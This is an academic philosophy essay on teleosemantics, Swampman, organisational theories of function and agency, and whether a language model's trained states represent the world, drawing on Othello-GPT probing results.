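I don't think this argument works. We can pick out the eagle's wings by descent and ask what selection favoured them for over, say, the last ten thousand generations. The number is arbitrary, but we can choose it without referring to function. We can also say what the eagle's eye is for without deciding whether an ancient amphibian's eye is the same type of thing. If the argument did work, it would do more damage to teleosemantics than to Dennett, since Millikan, Neander and Papineau all rely on selection to give present traits their functions.

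Dennett's argument is more convincing when it runs from humans to the robot. Human beings certainly have goals, and some of these conflict with the spread of our genes, as when people use contraception. So even if our genes built us for a purpose, as in Dennett's analogy, we can still have goals of our own. If so, the fact that the woman built the robot to protect her isn't a good reason to deny that it has goals, though it isn't a reason to say that it has them either.

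### Purposes that pass down a chain

*Teleosemantics & Swampman* raises the related worry that all intentionality except that of natural selection may be derived. A hammer has its purpose because people gave it one, and purposes may pass down longer chains in the same way. Evolution shaped people, people shaped the gradient-descent algorithm, and the algorithm shaped a language model by repeatedly adjusting a network to reduce its errors. The post therefore calls it baffling that Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental* credits human beings with original intentionality, and it suggests that the distinction between original and derived intentionality may be a distraction.

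The puzzle comes from treating two kinds of inheritance as one. The hammer got its purpose from people who were thinking about nails, but people got their functions from evolution, which wasn't thinking about anything. Neander can therefore say that our intentionality is original even though evolution gave us our functions. For the same reason, the length of the chain doesn't matter. From a language model's place in the chain, we can infer that people's purposes helped to shape it, but not whether it has goals too.

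### The sheepdog

Sheepdogs are a real example of a system that someone produced for a purpose and that also has goals. For generations, shepherds have bred from the dogs that gather sheep best. A shepherd then trains a young dog to go left or right, lie down or bring the flock in when he whistles. He wants the sheep in the pen so that he can shear them and sell the wool, but the dog knows nothing about wool.

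The dog obviously has some goals, because it looks for food and water and comes in out of the rain. An objector could say that herding is the shepherd's goal and not the dog's. Nicholson suggests something close to this in a footnote, where he writes that people who domesticate animals "hijack" the animals' activity so that it performs additional functions for people. On his account, the dog's own purpose is ultimately to maintain its organisation.

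But herding seems to be the dog's goal too. Suppose the shepherd falls asleep against a wall, and a ewe slips behind some rocks. The dog runs round the far side, finds her and drives her back to the others. If one way is blocked, it tries another. It is trying to get the ewe back to the flock, and it would do so even if the shepherd had changed his mind about shearing that day. If he woke up annoyed to find the flock crowded against his wall, the dog would have achieved its own goal while frustrating his.

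Most of the theories already discussed can agree that herding is a sheepdog's own goal. The dog's tendency to gather sheep has a selected-effect function, because dogs with that tendency left more descendants, even though shepherds did the selecting. Training has also shaped the dog's behavior, so Dretske can say that it learned some of its herding, and Butlin can say that it learned to take steps that are rewarded only later. Nicholson could reply that the dog herds only to get fed, but a keen dog may herd ducks or children without any prospect of food.

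A dog that a shepherd breeds and trains for his own purposes can still have goals, and one of them can even be to do what he wants done. This does little to show that a thermostat has goals, because the dog was already an animal that needed food and could be hurt, and the training worked on what it already wanted. A defender of Jonas can say that the dog took on a new goal only because it had others.

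Suppose, though, an engineer built a robot that gathered sheep as well as the dog does, for the same shepherd. Jonas and Nicholson would deny that the robot had a goal, and they might be right. But their reason couldn't be that the robot works for the shepherd, because the dog does too.

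## What makes a goal a system's own?

A sheepdog herds because of its ancestry and training, but it is also a living body that keeps itself going by eating, breathing and healing. Herding could be the dog's own goal because of its history or because of how its body is organised now. We can't tell which from ordinary dogs, because they have both. Philosophers try to separate the two by imagining a creature with the right kind of body and no history.

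### A replica without a past

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson (1987) imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, moves into Davidson's house, and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

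Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them. Nor can he mean *house* by "house", because he didn't learn the word in a setting that would give it that meaning. But Davidson says in a footnote that something that came together by accident, like Swampman, could think once it had had time to acquire a causal history with the things around it.

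Theories that rely on selected-effect functions imply that Swampman has no goals. He has no ancestors, so although his heart pumps, pumping isn't its function, and no state of his brain has the function of matching how things are or bringing anything about. On these theories, even if he turns on a tap and fills a glass, he isn't trying to get a drink. Millikan had already accepted this conclusion in 1984 about a similar double, which she said would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes.

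Theories that allow functions to come from learning imply that Swampman lacks goals only temporarily. If he opens a cupboard, finds biscuits, and gets into the habit of going back for more, Dretske could say that he has started to act. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that his brain would soon adjust his thoughts to fit his surroundings. He would then gain his first goals within hours, although his friends would notice no change. For Millikan, even a long life might not be enough, because she thinks we need a thinker's evolutionary history to determine how learning gives a thought its object.

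### Could Swampman make a mistake?

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan defends this conclusion by asking what would make any of Swampman's thoughts mistaken. Suppose he sees a woman in the garden and greets her as his wife, but she is his wife's sister, Elise. Davidson would have made a mistake, but the disjunction problem returns for Swampman, because his thought might have been about *the wife or Elise*, and so not mistaken.

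His history can't rule that out, and neither can his dispositions, because he would respond in the same way to Elise in poor light or to a lookalike visiting from Australia. He would also fail to recognise the wife in a good disguise. Counting only his actual encounters doesn't help, because they include his mistakes, and some of his thoughts, such as one about molybdenum, may never have anything to do with molybdenum again. Counting every possible encounter would let in lookalikes and conjuring tricks.

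Counting only encounters in normal conditions doesn't help either. Solid ground, air and some daylight are normal conditions for human beings, but people at a magicians' convention have them too. The normal conditions for recognising something also vary from person to person. Millikan can tell beeches from elms at a distance because she learned to do it in certain conditions, but Swampman hasn't learned anything yet.

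This is a good argument about thoughts of particular people, but less convincing about simpler thoughts. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, grants that Swampman may be unable to think about Papineau's wife or Nelson's Column, but finds it odd to deny that he could represent the water around his feet as wet and the bank as a good place to sit. If Swampman drinks a glass of clear poison, something has also obviously gone wrong, whatever his past, because the poison will kill him.

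Millikan would reply that calling this a failure assumes that his body is supposed to stay alive. She argues that Swampman isn't human, and that nothing about him is normal or abnormal. Human beings resemble one another because they descend from common ancestors and selection keeps weeding out harmful mutations. That is why a doctor can learn about one person's heart by studying other people's. Swampman resembles Davidson, who resembles other people, but no process connects Swampman with people in general. Without a species to compare him with, he is neither tall nor short, and thinking is no more the function of his brain than anything else it could be used for.

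Even if Millikan is right that Swampman isn't human, it doesn't follow that nothing can go wrong for him. If his heart stopped, his other organs would fail within minutes, and we can explain why without mentioning ancestry.

### Does it matter that he is imaginary?

Neander thought that we misjudge Swampman out of habit. In nature, anything as intricately organised as an eye comes from a process such as natural selection, so we learn to infer that a thing has a function from how it is built. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that this inference fails for Swampman's eyes, and teleosemanticists say the same about inferring that he has thoughts. This explains how the judgement could be false, but someone who already thinks that Swampman wants a drink can accept that we have this habit and deny that it misleads us about him.

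Papineau used to give a similar answer. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, he describes how a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, changed his mind by asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau thought it clearly wouldn't be. He first replied that Swamppeople might be conscious even if they had no beliefs or desires. But Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think it is all right to kill cows, which are presumably conscious too. Killing people is clearly worse because they have plans and relationships, and on Papineau's theory Swamppeople couldn't have plans.

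Papineau's new answer was that merely possible cases are irrelevant. When chemists say that water is H₂O, they are describing what actually fills rivers and quenches thirst. We can imagine a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst like water but has a different chemical composition. A thirsty traveller would gladly drink it, but this doesn't refute the chemists. Papineau likewise takes teleosemantics to say that selection has shaped the states that actually play the roles of beliefs and desires. In an imaginary world, states that selection hadn't shaped could play those roles, and we would care about the creatures that had them, but this wouldn't refute teleosemantics.

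This may protect teleosemantics, but it weakens the case that a goal needs a history. If a Swampman's plans would matter to us because of the role they play in him, they seem as much his own as anyone's are. Papineau also says that Swamppeople would pose a real threat to his theory if many of them existed.

In the 2022 paper, Papineau argues more directly that selection is essential to representation. Peter Schulte had objected that teleosemantics differs from the theory that water is H₂O. Water's composition explains how a glass of water behaves now, but a brain state's history doesn't explain its current behaviour, since Swampman's state behaves the same way without that history. Papineau replies that the essence of a kind explains why certain features recur together across its members. Animals that represent the world typically recognise the same thing from different angles, have many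 related signals for related conditions, and improve their responses by learning. These features evolved separately in many lineages, and common selective pressures explain why they occur together.

He compares such animals to aerial insectivores, which include swallows, dragonflies and some bats. Selection gave them all sharp senses, the ability to swoop, and large mouths or beaks. He concludes that nothing is an aerial insectivore unless such selection pressures have shaped it. But suppose lightning produced a replica of a bat, which then lived by catching moths in flight. It would be strange to deny that the replica was an aerial insectivore. Selection explains why there are so many aerial insectivores, but the replica seems to count as one because of what it does.

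### If Swampman is conscious

Swampman is also the basis of an argument from consciousness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives roughly as follows. Suppose Davidson was looking at something red when the lightning struck.

1. What conscious experiences someone has at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment.
2. Swampman is physically identical to Davidson as he was, so Swampman has a sensation of red.
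3. If he has a sensation of red, it seems to him that something red is there.
4. Its seeming to him that something red is there is an intentional state.

If all four claims are true, Swampman has an intentional state as soon as he exists, with no history at all.

Dretske rejected the first claim. He held that two physically identical bodies could have different experiences, so stepping on a nail might not hurt Swampman, even though he would yell and hop about. Neander and Papineau allow that Swampman could be conscious, but deny that a conscious being must have intentional states. The nail could then hurt him without the pain seeming to him to be in his foot. Dretske's answer is harder to believe, but Neander and Papineau's also has a problem, because a pain in the foot surely seems to be in the foot.

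Someone who accepts the argument could go further and adopt the phenomenal intentionality theory, which traces all intentionality at least partly to consciousness. Having the experience of seeing a red ball already involves the world seeming a certain way, so the experience can be accurate or inaccurate. On this view, Swampman's experience doesn't need ancestors or an interpreter to be about something. A goal would be a creature's own if the creature consciously wanted it, or if it derived from something the creature consciously wanted.

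This fits the common thought that nothing can matter to a thing that feels nothing. But feelings don't always reveal what someone is after. A toddler who is miserable because he needs sleep may feel only that he wants something, and that feeling doesn't settle whether he wants sleep or his mother. The view also has to explain goals that nobody is conscious of at the time. A woman saving up to visit Rome still wants to go while in dreamless sleep. She could become conscious of that want by waking up, which is why Searle requires only that an intentional state be potentially conscious. But then a signal in her visual system that could never become conscious would be about nothing, even if it guided her hand accurately.

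Millikan calls Searle's requirement dogmatic. She says people once thought unconscious thoughts were a contradiction, but accepted them after finding states that resembled thoughts in every other way that mattered. She asks why we shouldn't do the same with unconscious states that relate to the world exactly as conscious ones do. Searle would presumably deny that any unconscious states do. Their disagreement is therefore partly about the word "intentionality" and partly about whether consciousness is one of the things that matter.

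### Functions that need less history

Some philosophers accept that representation depends on functions but try to define functions without appealing to selection. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) proposes that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. If Swampman's heart stopped, it would still have the function of pumping, because pumping would contribute to his inclusive fitness.

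Nanay makes this precise using possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone. He sets aside the actual world and says that a trait has the function of doing F if, in some fairly similar possible world, the trait does F and this adds to the organism's fitness, and that world is more similar to ours than any in which the trait does F without adding to its fitness. The similarity requirement rules out silly functions. If people could kill predators by wiggling their ears, wiggling would help them survive, but a world where that happens is too different from ours to count.

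Nanay applies his theory of content only to states that directly guide action, so it doesn't cover Swampman's beliefs about philosophy. To pick up a glass, Swampman has to represent its position, size and weight. A state represents the glass's position if carrying information about that position would contribute to his fitness. On this account, even a brand-new Swampman could misjudge where the glass is.

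One difficulty is that, for Nanay, which worlds are similar enough depends on what we are trying to explain. Swampman's thought might then be about the glass only relative to someone's explanatory interests, and intrinsic intentionality isn't supposed to depend on those. The appeal to fitness also causes trouble. Swampman has no relatives, and if Davidson had been sterile, Swampman would have no prospect of children either, so nothing his heart did could help pass on his genes. If function depends on inclusive fitness, his heart would have no function, although he would die without it.

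Gualtiero Piccinini avoids the second problem by defining functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these goals include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A sensory state represents that something is so if the system that produces it has the function of making it carry that information, and if the state can guide behaviour accordingly.

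Justin Garson argued in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* (2019) that the main theories of function that claim to do without history, including those based on contributions to goals, still rely on it. If an illness blinded everyone tomorrow, eyes would no longer regularly help anyone survive, but they would still be for seeing. To say so, we have to count people who could see before the illness. Piccinini's theory allows for this, because the population that determines what is regular can extend into the past. His theory therefore needs some history, but much less than Millikan's. It isn't obvious which population Swampman belongs to, if Millikan is right that he isn't human.

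Piccinini's theory also begins with a list of an organism's goals. Most people would agree that survival belongs on it, but we still need to know why an organism has that goal and a thermostat doesn't.

### Parts that keep one another going

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno tried to answer this in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). They define a part's function by its place in a system that maintains itself. A part has a function if

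1. it contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
2. that organisation in turn produces and maintains the part; and
3. the system has different parts that contribute in different ways.

A heart meets these conditions. It pumps blood, which carries oxygen to the breathing muscles, the gut and the heart itself, and the lungs and gut supply what the heart needs to keep beating. Its thumping contributes nothing to this, so hearts aren't for thumping on this theory. Selected-effect theories have the same result, but this theory bases it on how the body works now rather than on past selection. The third condition excludes a candle flame. The flame's heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air, so the flame helps to maintain itself, but it doesn't have distinct parts that do different jobs.

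On this view, Swampman's organs have functions almost from the start. Lightning made his heart, but within minutes his lungs and blood are maintaining it. The theory does depend on a little history, because parts take time to maintain one another.

Malfunction is harder to explain, since a stopped heart contributes nothing. Mossio and colleagues can answer that the rest of the body still depends on pumping and will collapse without it. This answer works for hearts, but a man who has been blind since birth survives without any contribution from his eyes. Neander could still say his eyes are for seeing, because that is what eyes were selected for.

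A system can have functions without acting. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must be an *individual* that distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. Its relation to those surroundings must be *asymmetrical*, meaning that it is a source of activity and can change how it interacts with them. Its activity must also be *normative*, meaning that the agent regulates it by a standard it can meet or fail to meet. For the simplest agents, that standard comes from what they need to keep existing.

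The bacterium *E. coli* seems to meet all three conditions. It makes its own membrane and internal machinery, it changes how it swims, and it does so in ways that help it find food. When a current sweeps it along, its position changes but it hasn't acted. A thermostat fails the first condition because it doesn't make or maintain itself.

Self-maintenance gives a reason to attribute a goal to an animal and not to its heart, since the heart can't maintain itself without the rest of the animal. But it doesn't always single out one system. A white blood cell makes its own membrane and chases bacteria, so it may be an agent inside another agent. Some people will find that acceptable, because the cell's pursuit of a bacterium doesn't count as the person pursuing a goal.

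### Looking ahead

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) separate some of what the three conditions combine. They call a system *autonomous* if it rebuilds the structures that make its own activity possible, and *goal-directed* if it tends to stay in a state that lets it continue. An *agent* must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They add *open-endedness*, the ability of a system to change what it takes for it to stay viable. These abilities didn't have to evolve in this order.

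They think theories like that of Barandiaran and colleagues are too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also tend to return to a stable condition. The objection is a little unfair, since the requirement that an agent be an individual already excludes the thermostat. But it does show what anticipation adds to self-maintenance. A cell that repairs a hole in its membrane is maintaining itself, while a squirrel that buries nuts in autumn is preparing for a shortage that hasn't begun. *E. coli* qualifies if comparing past concentrations counts as anticipating where conditions will be better.

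Beni and Friston also emphasise the future in *Carving teleology at its joints* (2024). They argue that a system with human-like agency models what would happen if it acted in different ways. Its goals are the future states it intends, whether or not they come about, so people can have goals but the weather can't. Beni and Friston derive this view from the free energy principle, which describes systems as reducing the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that such descriptions can also fit pendulums and candles, so fitting one doesn't show that a system sustains itself.

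*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) uses the agency of organisms to explain intentionality. It defends the view that natural selection is a statistical summary of what happens to individuals and not a cause, just as a country's death rate sums up individual deaths without causing them. The paper argues that if selection causes nothing, it can't give traits their purposes, as Millikan's and Neander's theories require. Its alternative, *agential teleosemantics*, looks for the causes of adaptive evolution in how individual organisms develop and adapt to their circumstances.

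Even if selection is only a summary, it summarizes real events. Particular hearts kept particular animals alive, and those animals had offspring with hearts. A teleosemanticist could try to define functions in terms of those events. Agential teleosemantics also needs an account of agency that doesn't presuppose intentional states. The three conditions could provide one if an organism can regulate its activity by a standard without representing that standard.

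### Information that keeps a system alive

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2018) offered a way to measure how far a system depends on information to keep itself going. In *Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-equilibrium Statistical Physics*, they compare how well a system survives with its information intact and with that information scrambled. Scrambling leaves the system in the same kinds of state as before, equally often, but removes the correlation between those states and the environment. The value of the information is

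ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled),

where V is the system's viability at some later time. The *semantic information* is the least information that would have to remain for viability to stay as high as it actually is.

Suppose a forager sets out each morning. Food is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the wind is equally likely to be blowing from the north or the south. The forager stores one bit about the food's location and one about the wind's direction, and both are always correct. It goes to the side indicated by the food bit. It has a 0.9 chance of surviving the day if it finds food and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. The wind doesn't affect its survival.

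| What we scramble | Information left | Chance of surviving the day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 0.9 |
| Wind bit | 1 bit | 0.9 |
| Food bit | 1 bit | 0.6 |
| Both | 0 bits | 0.6 |

Without the food bit, the forager finds food half the time, so its chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The information is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The food bit alone preserves the forager's full chance of survival, so the forager has one bit of semantic information. The wind bit correlates with the wind just as well, but it isn't semantic because losing it doesn't lower the forager's chance of survival.

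Information can also be harmful. If someone crossed the forager's nerves so that it always walked away from the food, it would still store a bit about the food, but its chance of survival would be 0.3. Scrambling that bit would raise the chance to 0.6, so the bit would be worth −0.3.

For simplicity, the example measures viability by the chance of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use low entropy, meaning that the system is likely to be in one of relatively few possible states. A living body has far fewer possible arrangements than its scattered remains do. But a system can have low entropy without being alive. An animal that freezes solid may keep a very orderly body, and we wouldn't want to say that the information that led it to freeze had served it well.

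The measure also can't identify when a particular state is mistaken. Suppose the food bit is right only nine times in ten. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account, the "left" state then gives the forager a probability of 0.9 for food on the left and 0.1 for food on the right. If the food is on the right, something unlikely has happened, but the probabilities weren't false. Millikan could say that "left" represented food on the left and was wrong. The measure identifies information that matters to a system, but identifying errors also requires something like her mapping rule.

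The measure also doesn't show that a system maintains itself. Suppose a thermostat keeps the pipes in an empty house from freezing, and a burst pipe would cause a flood that destroyed the thermostat. Scrambling the thermostat's information about the temperature would lower its chance of lasting the winter, so that information would count as semantic. If the thermostat were moved to a house with no pipes, the information would stop being semantic, even though the thermostat worked exactly as before. Mossio and colleagues would say the thermostat has no function of its own in either house, because it doesn't produce or repair its own parts.

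### A salmon, a rescuer and a lighthouse

Many Pacific salmon find their way from the ocean to the stream where they hatched, partly by remembering its smell. They stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die soon afterwards. If an animal's goals are whatever keeps it alive, spawning can't be one of them. Scrambling the salmon's memory of the smell wouldn't obviously shorten its life, so the memory might carry no semantic information on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, even though the fish relies on it to find the stream.

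Organisational theorists can reply that the self-maintaining system includes more than one fish. López-Díaz and Gershenson count a part as functional if it helps to maintain *or reproduce* the organisation that makes its activity possible. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno treat parents and offspring as belonging to one organisation that outlasts each of them. Spawning helps to maintain that larger organisation, but because it spans generations, it is less clear why the goal should belong to the fish that is swimming upstream. A selected-effect theory explains spawning more simply, since salmon that spawned left descendants, but it doesn't explain why the goal belongs to the salmon rather than to its genes.

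People can have goals that have nothing to do with their own survival or reproduction. Suppose a childless woman runs into a burning house to save a stranger's son. She knows she may die, and saving him would neither maintain her body nor continue her family line. Yet saving the boy is clearly her own goal. Barandiaran and Di Paolo have suggested that habits and ways of life can also maintain themselves, as when playing the violin makes someone more inclined to play it. But the woman may never have done anything brave before, and she is trying to save the boy, so it is hard to argue that her goal is to maintain herself as a certain kind of person. Papineau could attribute her goal to a desire, although to explain a desire this specific he would need his account of how people combine basic concepts.

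A machine that maintains itself raises the opposite problem. Suppose engineers build a robot to keep a lighthouse lit on a remote island. It collects its own energy, mines metal, makes its own replacement parts, and repairs the machines that make them. Its parts meet the three conditions of Mossio and colleagues. If it also changes its route to avoid the tide, it plausibly meets the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. So on the organisational view it has goals of its own, even though engineers designed it and neither natural selection nor learning has shaped it.

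But finding metal would be one of the robot's own goals, while keeping the lamp lit apparently wouldn't, because the lamp does nothing to maintain the robot. This is odd, since the robot may tend the lamp every night and use its last spare part to mend it. If passing ships started leaving metal on the beach whenever the lamp was lit, tending the lamp would help maintain the robot, so it could become one of the robot's own goals, even if the robot still chose what to do in the same way.

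The robot and the rescuer show that a system can get some of its goals from keeping itself going and still have others. If the robot gave up metal to keep the lamp lit in every kind of weather, that would be a reason to think that keeping it lit was one of the robot's goals too. A defender of the organisational view could argue that only the rescuer's sacrifice is her own, because she is alive and can lose something by it. But this robot can wear out and stop for good, so the defender would have to say what she can lose that the robot can't.

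## Are a language model's states about the world?

A language model doesn't make or repair its own parts, so those parts have no functions on the organisational view. Natural selection didn't shape it either. But it has learned, and most teleosemanticists accept learning as a source of functions. If a model's states are about lakes or people, that is probably because of its training.

### What training rewards

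Training usually has two stages. In the first, *pre-training*, a network learns to predict the next word in texts that people have written, much as AlexNet learned to label pictures. After each prediction, a program adjusts the network's *weights*, the strengths of its connections, to make the actual next word more probable. The weights store what the network has learned. When the network processes a particular text, it produces temporary patterns of numbers called *activations*. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) suggest that the activations, rather than the weights, represent the world.

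Suppose a lake is 80 metres deep, but an old guidebook printed 60 by mistake, and nine out of ten later texts copied it. The usual measure of a network's error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If it gives "60" a probability of 0.9 and "80" a probability of 0.1, its average error on these texts is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33.

If the network gives "80" a probability of 0.9 instead, its average error is about 2.08. Pre-training therefore pushes the network towards "60". The real depth affects training only through its influence on what people wrote.

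The later stage, *fine-tuning*, often uses human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Engineers train a second network to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the second network. If the rankers have read a recent survey of the lake, "80 metres" will now score higher than "60 metres".

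### Five kinds of grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. He asked how a system that has only symbols could have states that mean something apart from anyone's interpretation. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about language models, which work with lists of numbers instead of symbols but seem just as cut off from the world.

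The usual answer is that a model's states need "grounding", but researchers use this word for at least five different relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it would connect a model's state for "lake" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Lakes |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of how lakes look, or of the movements used in swimming |
| Relational | Other words, such as "water" and "shore" |
| Communicative | What the people in a conversation agree that they are talking about |
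| Epistemic | Entries about lakes in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, and we would still have to explain how the second representation came to be about, say, lakes. A set of words can also be coherent without fitting the actual world, so its coherence doesn't explain what the words refer to.

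Adding pictures and sounds to the training data doesn't solve the problem by itself. If implants recorded everything millions of people saw, heard and did throughout their lives, a network could learn to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would connect the word "lake" with glitter, cold and splashing, and would have far more information about lakes than a model trained only on text. But it would still only be continuing records of other people's dealings with lakes.

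To explain reference, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories like Dretske's, Neander's and Shea's. These theories require a state to carry natural information about a thing and to have a function, acquired through learning or selection, that it can fail to perform. They think language models can easily meet the information requirement. Texts about lakes carry information about lakes because people who had seen or measured lakes wrote them. Models get this information indirectly, but most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it because they have heard about it from others.

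The comparison with uranium isn't exact, because someone who hears about uranium already knows about rocks and metals at first hand, while a model trained only on text knows nothing at first hand. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages about coconuts without ever having seen one. Most people would say the octopus doesn't understand the messages, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything. For reference, they require only the correlation and a suitable function, though the function is much harder to find than the correlation.

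### Does feedback make truth part of the job?

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next word, from any *ultimate* functions it performs by predicting words. Whether a prediction is right depends only on the text, so they doubt that the proximate function can make the model's states refer to the world. Feedback on truthfulness is different, because an answer's truth depends on the world. If a model trained on such feedback still wrongly gives the lake's depth as 60 metres, it has failed at something it learned to do, and they conclude that it has misrepresented the lake. The model needn't succeed often to represent the world, just as a beaver's splash represents danger even if most splashes are false alarms.

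However, people reward answers they *believe* to be true. Suppose they compare answers to 100 questions about lakes and have the facts right for 90 of them. Answers that match their beliefs win all 100 comparisons, while answers that match the facts win only 90. The beaver's false alarms wasted energy and did nothing to keep the habit going, but the model's ten false answers earn as much reward as its true ones. The history of training therefore suggests that the model's function is to say what the people ranking its answers believe, not what is true.

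The argument from feedback works best where the facts determine which answers succeed. If the reward depended on measuring the lake with a weighted line, agreeing with a mistaken expert would not be rewarded. Changing the feedback in this way would be a better reply than saying that the designers wanted truth and chose people who were usually right, since the latter would make the function depend on the designers' purposes, as a thermostat's does.

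Even if a language model had the function of giving true answers, that wouldn't show which of its activations represent the lake. In describing the function this way, we also assume that the sentence "The lake is 80 metres deep" is about the lake, which is true because English speakers use the sentence that way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a weaker claim about models that have only learned to predict text. They suggest that a prompt can give such a model a temporary function. For example, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour names paired with numerical codes for the colours, then asked it for the codes for other colour names. Whether its answers were right depended on the colours as well as the words. But the prompt only provided examples and didn't reward or correct the model's attempts, so it is unclear why the model should have acquired a function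 from the prompt.

They also suggest, more tentatively, that pre-training alone might be enough for games. If a text contains lists of moves, the best way to predict the next move may be to learn the rules. The model might then acquire the function of predicting legal moves, and its states could be about the game.

On this view, some systems with cameras or bodies have a weaker claim to states about the world than a text-only model trained with feedback. CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, has no obvious function of getting anything right about the world. In a robot called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps such as "find an apple", and the robot carries them out. The robot's success or failure at finding the apple never changes the language model, so the robot's body does not help ground the model's states.

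### Is training a kind of selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein think we don't need feedback to find functions in a language model, because all training is a form of selection. Weights that reduce error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do. A pattern of weights therefore has the function of doing whatever it did to reduce error.

They acknowledge that mutations are random while changes to weights are directed. Suppose a single weight *w* determines the probability of the correct next word, with

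p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

If *w* is 0, the probability is 0.5. The training program calculates that raising *w* would reduce the error, and raises *w* to 0.4, which makes the probability about 0.6. A random mutation would be just as likely to lower *w* to −0.4, which would make the probability about 0.4. Selection would then have to eliminate the organisms with the worse version.

Goldstein and Levinstein say this difference doesn't matter, because both processes give us a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That conclusion is a little hasty, because selected-effect functions come from past successes. A mutation spreads because it has already helped, but the program changes a weight because it has calculated that the change *would* help, so when the weight first reaches 0.4, that value hasn't yet contributed to any success.

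But it soon acquires some. The network then processes many more texts, and the program would change the weight again if it made the predictions worse, so the weight stays near 0.4 partly because of what it does at that value. This is more like learning in one animal than selection in a population, since the program keeps adjusting the same network. But learning can confer functions too, so this difference hardly weakens their argument.

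It is harder to show that a language model's states have content than that they have functions. A heart has a function but isn't about anything. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) imagines an artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. A network could still learn to predict texts in that language through the same kind of training, so training alone can't make a network's states be about the world.

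Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world could be an efficient *means* of predicting words. A network would predict a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics. Training would then preserve certain states because they matched physical facts.

This is plausible where writers usually get the facts right, but in the lake case, a state that matched the real depth would have made the network's predictions worse. We could say that the network misrepresents the depth, but it seems at least as natural to say that it correctly represents what people write about the depth, since matching what people write explains all its successes and matching the lake explains only some. By contrast, a diver who believes the guidebook plans her dive around that belief, and the dive may go badly if the belief doesn't match the lake. The network's states are never used in this way during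 pre-training.

### Looking inside

The best early evidence about what such states do comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss in detail. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a board. It learned to predict legal moves. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the network did equally well on games that began with one the researchers had left out of its training, so it hadn't just memorised games.

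To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers used *probes*, which are separate, usually simple networks that learn to predict some fact from another network's activations. These probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time.

That result shows that the activations carried information about the board, but not that Othello-GPT used it. The list of moves determines where every piece is, so if the activations only recorded the moves, a probe that had learned the rules could have computed the board from that record. The researchers therefore altered the activations to match a board with a different piece on one square. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the predicted moves were illegal in the actual game.

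This fits Millikan's theory well. The network's earlier layers produce the activations, its later layers use them, and training has shaped the layers to work together. The later layers can predict legal moves in the usual way only if the activations match the position in the game. When the researchers changed the activations to correspond to a white piece on a square that held a black one, the network misrepresented that square. The case resembles that of the toad whose brain responds to an electrode as if prey were there.

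It is less clear that a position in Othello is part of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the rules work like a grammar, making some "moves" acceptable and others not. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that pieces and positions belong to the game, not to the language describing it. But suppose a computer had printed all the lists of moves and nobody had ever played. The network would have learned in the same way, and its states would have corresponded to positions in an abstract game, even though no physical board existed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that networks can have representations than that those representations are about physical things.

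Places and dates are clearer examples of things outside language. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, a language model trained on text. They also found individual units that reliably tracked location or time. Like the Othello probes, these results show that the activations contain the information, but further experiments are needed to show what the model does with it. Other researchers have used interventions to find states that language models use for grammatical number and for recalling facts.

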